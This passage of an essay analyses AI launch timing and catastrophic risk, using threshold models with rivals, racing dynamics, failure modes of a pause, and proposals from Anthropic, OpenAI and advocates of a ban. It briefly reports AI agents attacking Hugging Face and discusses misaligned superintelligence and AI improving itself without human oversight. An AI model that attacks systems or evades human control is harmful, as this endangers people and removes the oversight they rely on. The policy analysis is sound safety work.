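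OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes several layers of protection, including aligning, isolating and monitoring models. IT之家 reports that OpenAI also requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, throughout training. British regulators require similar documents from nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms, but an outside authority reviews those, while OpenAI reviews its own.

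Anthropic announced a further slowdown on 30 November. It paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company called the postponement a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models.

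Six weeks is short by the standards of the timing models. If safety work cuts a 20% risk by a tenth each year, a six-week delay lowers it by about 0.24 percentage points. People now alive would still gain from that delay, since they need a cut of only about 0.06 points to benefit. These pauses show that companies can stop for weeks at considerable expense, but it is much less clear whether one would hold back a finished system for ten years.

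### Total risk or added risk

Anthropic's condition about competitors raises the question of whether a limit should cover the total risk or the risk from a developer's own launch. If a rival will soon launch a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone, a developer who launches first at 15% lowers the total risk, but its own launch still has a 15% chance of killing everyone.

OpenAI's 2025 framework also takes added risk into account. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, say so publicly and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

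We can add a rival to Binder's timing model, in which the planner cares only about humanity's survival. Suppose the rival launches at a yearly rate λ, with a catastrophe probability q. Waiting a little longer makes our own system safer, which is worth r·p. It also lets the rival launch first, which costs λ(q − p), and exposes humanity to background risk, which costs x(1 − p). Setting the gain equal to the costs gives the launch threshold:

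p* = (x + λq)/(x + λ + r)

With a background risk of 0.1% and a 10% yearly cut in our own risk, the thresholds are:

| Average time until the rival launches | Rival's risk is 5% | Rival's risk is 20% | Rival's risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 10 years | 2.9% | 10% | 25% |
| 2 years | 4.3% | 17% | 41% |

A dangerous rival can therefore raise the acceptable risk more than fortyfold. But competition gives humanity a reason to hurry only if the rival's system is more dangerous than ours. If the two systems are always equally safe, q equals p, the term with λ disappears, and the threshold returns to 0.9%.

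Each developer is likely to believe that its rivals will launch riskier systems than its own. Suppose two companies have systems with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and each thinks the other's risk is 20% and expects the other to launch in about two years. Each would conclude that it should launch immediately to preempt the other, although neither would launch at a risk above 0.9% without a rival. A limit on total risk would require them to compare their evidence before launching.

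The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar dilemma in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, can take a job developing them and work slowly, or leave it to a more enthusiastic colleague. Williams thought that a theory that simply tells George to take the job misses his special responsibility for his own actions. A developer who accepts a fixed limit for this reason would refuse to launch at 15% even if the rival's launch were certain. The refusal would keep the developer from imposing the risk itself, but it would not protect the people whom the rival endangers.

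Added risk can also look harmless when it is split among developers. If five developers each launch a system with a separate 1% risk, each can say that it added only 1%, but the total is nearly 5%.

### Racing and the most optimistic developer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models how competition affects safety. Each of n teams chooses a safety level s, the chance that its system will be safe if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Capabilities vary randomly between 0 and μ. The parameter e measures how much a team dislikes losing to a safe rival, from 0 (indifferent) to 1 (as bad as a catastrophe).

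If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small increase in safety helps a team with probability 1/n, the chance that it wins. The same increase lowers its chance of winning by 1/μ, and losing costs it e·s. The two effects balance when

s = μ/(n·e)

or the teams choose complete safety if this is above 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams accept a 50% risk of catastrophe and five accept 80%. If two teams would mind losing only half as much, they choose complete safety. The numbers come from a very stylised race, but the model gives a good reason to share the gains from a launch, because teams that expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues also find that the danger can increase when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

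Developers can launch a dangerous system even when they are not rivals. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who all want to do good and can each act alone. If they estimate the value of an action separately, whether it happens depends on the most optimistic estimate. For example, if each of ten developers has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe enough to launch, the chance that at least one launches it is about 40%.

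"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that when any one of several parties could act alone, they should give up some independence, for example by following the group's majority. Otherwise, the developer that most underestimates the risk could deploy even if all the others decide against it. A shared risk limit helps only if the developers also share a risk estimate, because the curse comes from errors in their separate estimates. Giving every developer a veto would create the opposite problem, because one mistaken developer could block a safe system. If each of ten developers had an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe system, at least one would block it about 40% of the time.

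### When safer systems are launched sooner

Binder's model also shows why self-interested actors accept more risk than humanity should. A government may fear a war that would destroy it but leave most of humanity alive. If it puts the chance of such a war at 1% a year, its launch threshold is 8.7%, compared with 0.94% for humanity as a whole. A 75-year-old leader who wanted only to live longer, and who had a 3.5% yearly risk of death, would launch at a risk of about 24%.

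Sharing a safety technique could therefore increase the total risk. Suppose a new technique lowers the risk of the government's system from 12% to 7.2%. The government now launches, although humanity would be better off waiting.

The result also depends on a condition that Binder doesn't spell out. Without the technique, the government would have waited about three years until ordinary safety work brought the risk down to 8.7%, then launched. The technique makes that launch safer, so sharing it does harm only if something better would have happened during those three years, such as a much safer launch by someone else or an agreement to wait. For example, if a careful developer would have launched at a 1% risk after two years, sharing the technique raises the total risk from a little over 1% to 7.2%. This is a reason to pair sharing safety techniques with agreements on when to launch, but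 only a weak reason to keep the techniques secret.

### How a pause can fail

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits. Several involve pauses that fail to stop all dangerous development. Development may move to less scrupulous companies or countries, or continue in secret in breach of a treaty. An exemption for national security could shift AI work to the military. Badly designed rules might add paperwork without reducing the danger. If hardware and algorithms keep improving while AI development stops, progress could be explosive when the pause ends.

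Other failures come from stopping too much or for too long. A temporary pause could become permanent, and enforcing it could require a system of control that makes society more totalitarian. The economy might shrink, which could increase conflict. The world would also remain exposed for longer to existing AI and to other dangers that better AI could reduce.

The remaining failures are political. A pause that comes too early may make people less willing to pause later, and people who warn of disasters that don't happen may lose credibility. Campaigns could alert governments to AI's strategic importance, drive some supporters to violence, or provoke companies to unite against safety researchers. The 2023 open letter that asked developers to pause for six months may have come too early. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reports that Anthropic's chief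 executive, Dario Amodei, thinks it did, because models could not yet act as coherent agents.

All of these are plausible, but Bostrom gives no probabilities, and racing could also bring secrecy, military control and international conflict. The worse a pause could backfire, the more likely it must be to succeed to be worthwhile. Suppose a one-year pause lowers a 20% launch risk by two percentage points if it works and raises it by three if it backfires. Allowing for the people who die during the year, the pause needs at least a 71% chance of working to be worthwhile.

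Bostrom then compares three kinds of pause:

| Who pauses | Main attraction | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer, using up its lead | Needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up | The lead may be only a few months |
| One government, by law | Can last longer | Bureaucracy, military exemptions, a pause that outlasts its purpose |
| Many governments, by treaty | Can cover military projects if inspectors can verify it | Cheating, permanent prohibition, oppressive enforcement |

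He finds the first relatively attractive. Its value depends on the burst of safety progress he expects once AGI exists, which could nearly halve the risk during a three-month lead. If research instead removes a tenth of the risk each year, the same lead lowers a 50% risk only to 48.7%, and a longer pause would require rivals to agree.

He also considers a law allowing deployment once a system meets safety standards. He thinks this might be better than a moratorium in theory, but that sensible criteria would be hard to specify precisely. For a close race between the United States and China, he suggests suspending large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

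### Slowing down together

Early in 2026, Häggström criticised Amodei for insisting on pushing AI capabilities forward and ending an essay with "We have no time to lose." By September, Amodei had changed his position, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

The Anthropic co-founder's two reasons for pacing AI development are that AI has begun to help build its successors and that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that more capable misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to 12 months. He believes "an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

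This optimism about research implies a strict launch threshold. If two more years would halve the risk, people now alive should wait until the risk is about 2%, compared with 6% if research removes a tenth of it each year. Someone who believes Amodei's claim therefore has a strong reason to keep waiting after the first two years, as long as progress continues at that rate.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Amodei also wants companies to admit permanent outside evaluators with access like that of employees, democratic countries to coordinate limits on the speed of progress, and the United States to seek agreement with China. He still rejects stopping altogether, because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks safe development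 is possible.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains that these limits would rise as safety techniques and human capabilities improved, and that a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity (a score for how well a model predicts the next word in a text) and other tests.

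OpenAI does not say what the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Outsiders also cannot verify its perplexity scores. Publishing capability scores without enforceable limits might intensify a race, if Armstrong and colleagues are right about the effects of such information. Amodei would give public agencies or licensed third parties the power to block training or deployment. He would also require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

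Amodei's proposal is stronger because it doesn't rely on companies to police each other. OpenAI says that its September pause hurt it competitively, and that a company slowing down on its own cannot tell whether others are doing the same. Anthropic plans to publish a further policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

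The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts Anthropic's broader strategy of staying near the front and setting an example. The strategy encourages rivals to copy good practices, but also to race. He thinks this is a poor trade-off because he considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, and particularly since Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without being in the lead.

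Governments may not cooperate on a slowdown. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected one and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. That complaint has some basis, because Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts its access to advanced chips. The two governments have since set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but far short of an agreement on how fast to develop AI.

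### The case for prohibition

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think slowing down is not enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train AI systems without being able to choose the goals that result. They think a superintelligence would probably have goals incompatible with human survival and would be able to achieve them. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive the first failure with a superintelligence to try again.

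They want an international ban on developing more advanced AI and on research into better algorithms, and they want the necessary computer chips to be monitored. They suggest that nobody be allowed to keep more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international supervision. Countries would have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre if diplomacy failed.

Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion doesn't require a limit as strict as Russell's. If the risk is 99% and research cannot reduce it, Bostrom's life-year criterion also rules out a launch. If research can cut the risk by a tenth each year, the best wait under the same criterion is about 26 years, assuming realistic death rates. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect such progress from current methods. Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and suggest using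 genetic engineering to produce exceptionally intelligent people who could guide the transition.

The dispute between Amodei and the advocates of a ban is therefore mainly about what research can achieve. Amodei thinks current models can teach us a great deal about how to build AI well. Yudkowsky and Soares think that lessons from systems too weak to defeat us may fail on the first system that can. If they are right, neither an extra year or two nor a brief pause after AGI exists would add much safety. If Amodei is right, a long ban would let many people die after researchers could have made a launch reasonably safe, so any ban should include criteria for recognising that point and ending the ban.
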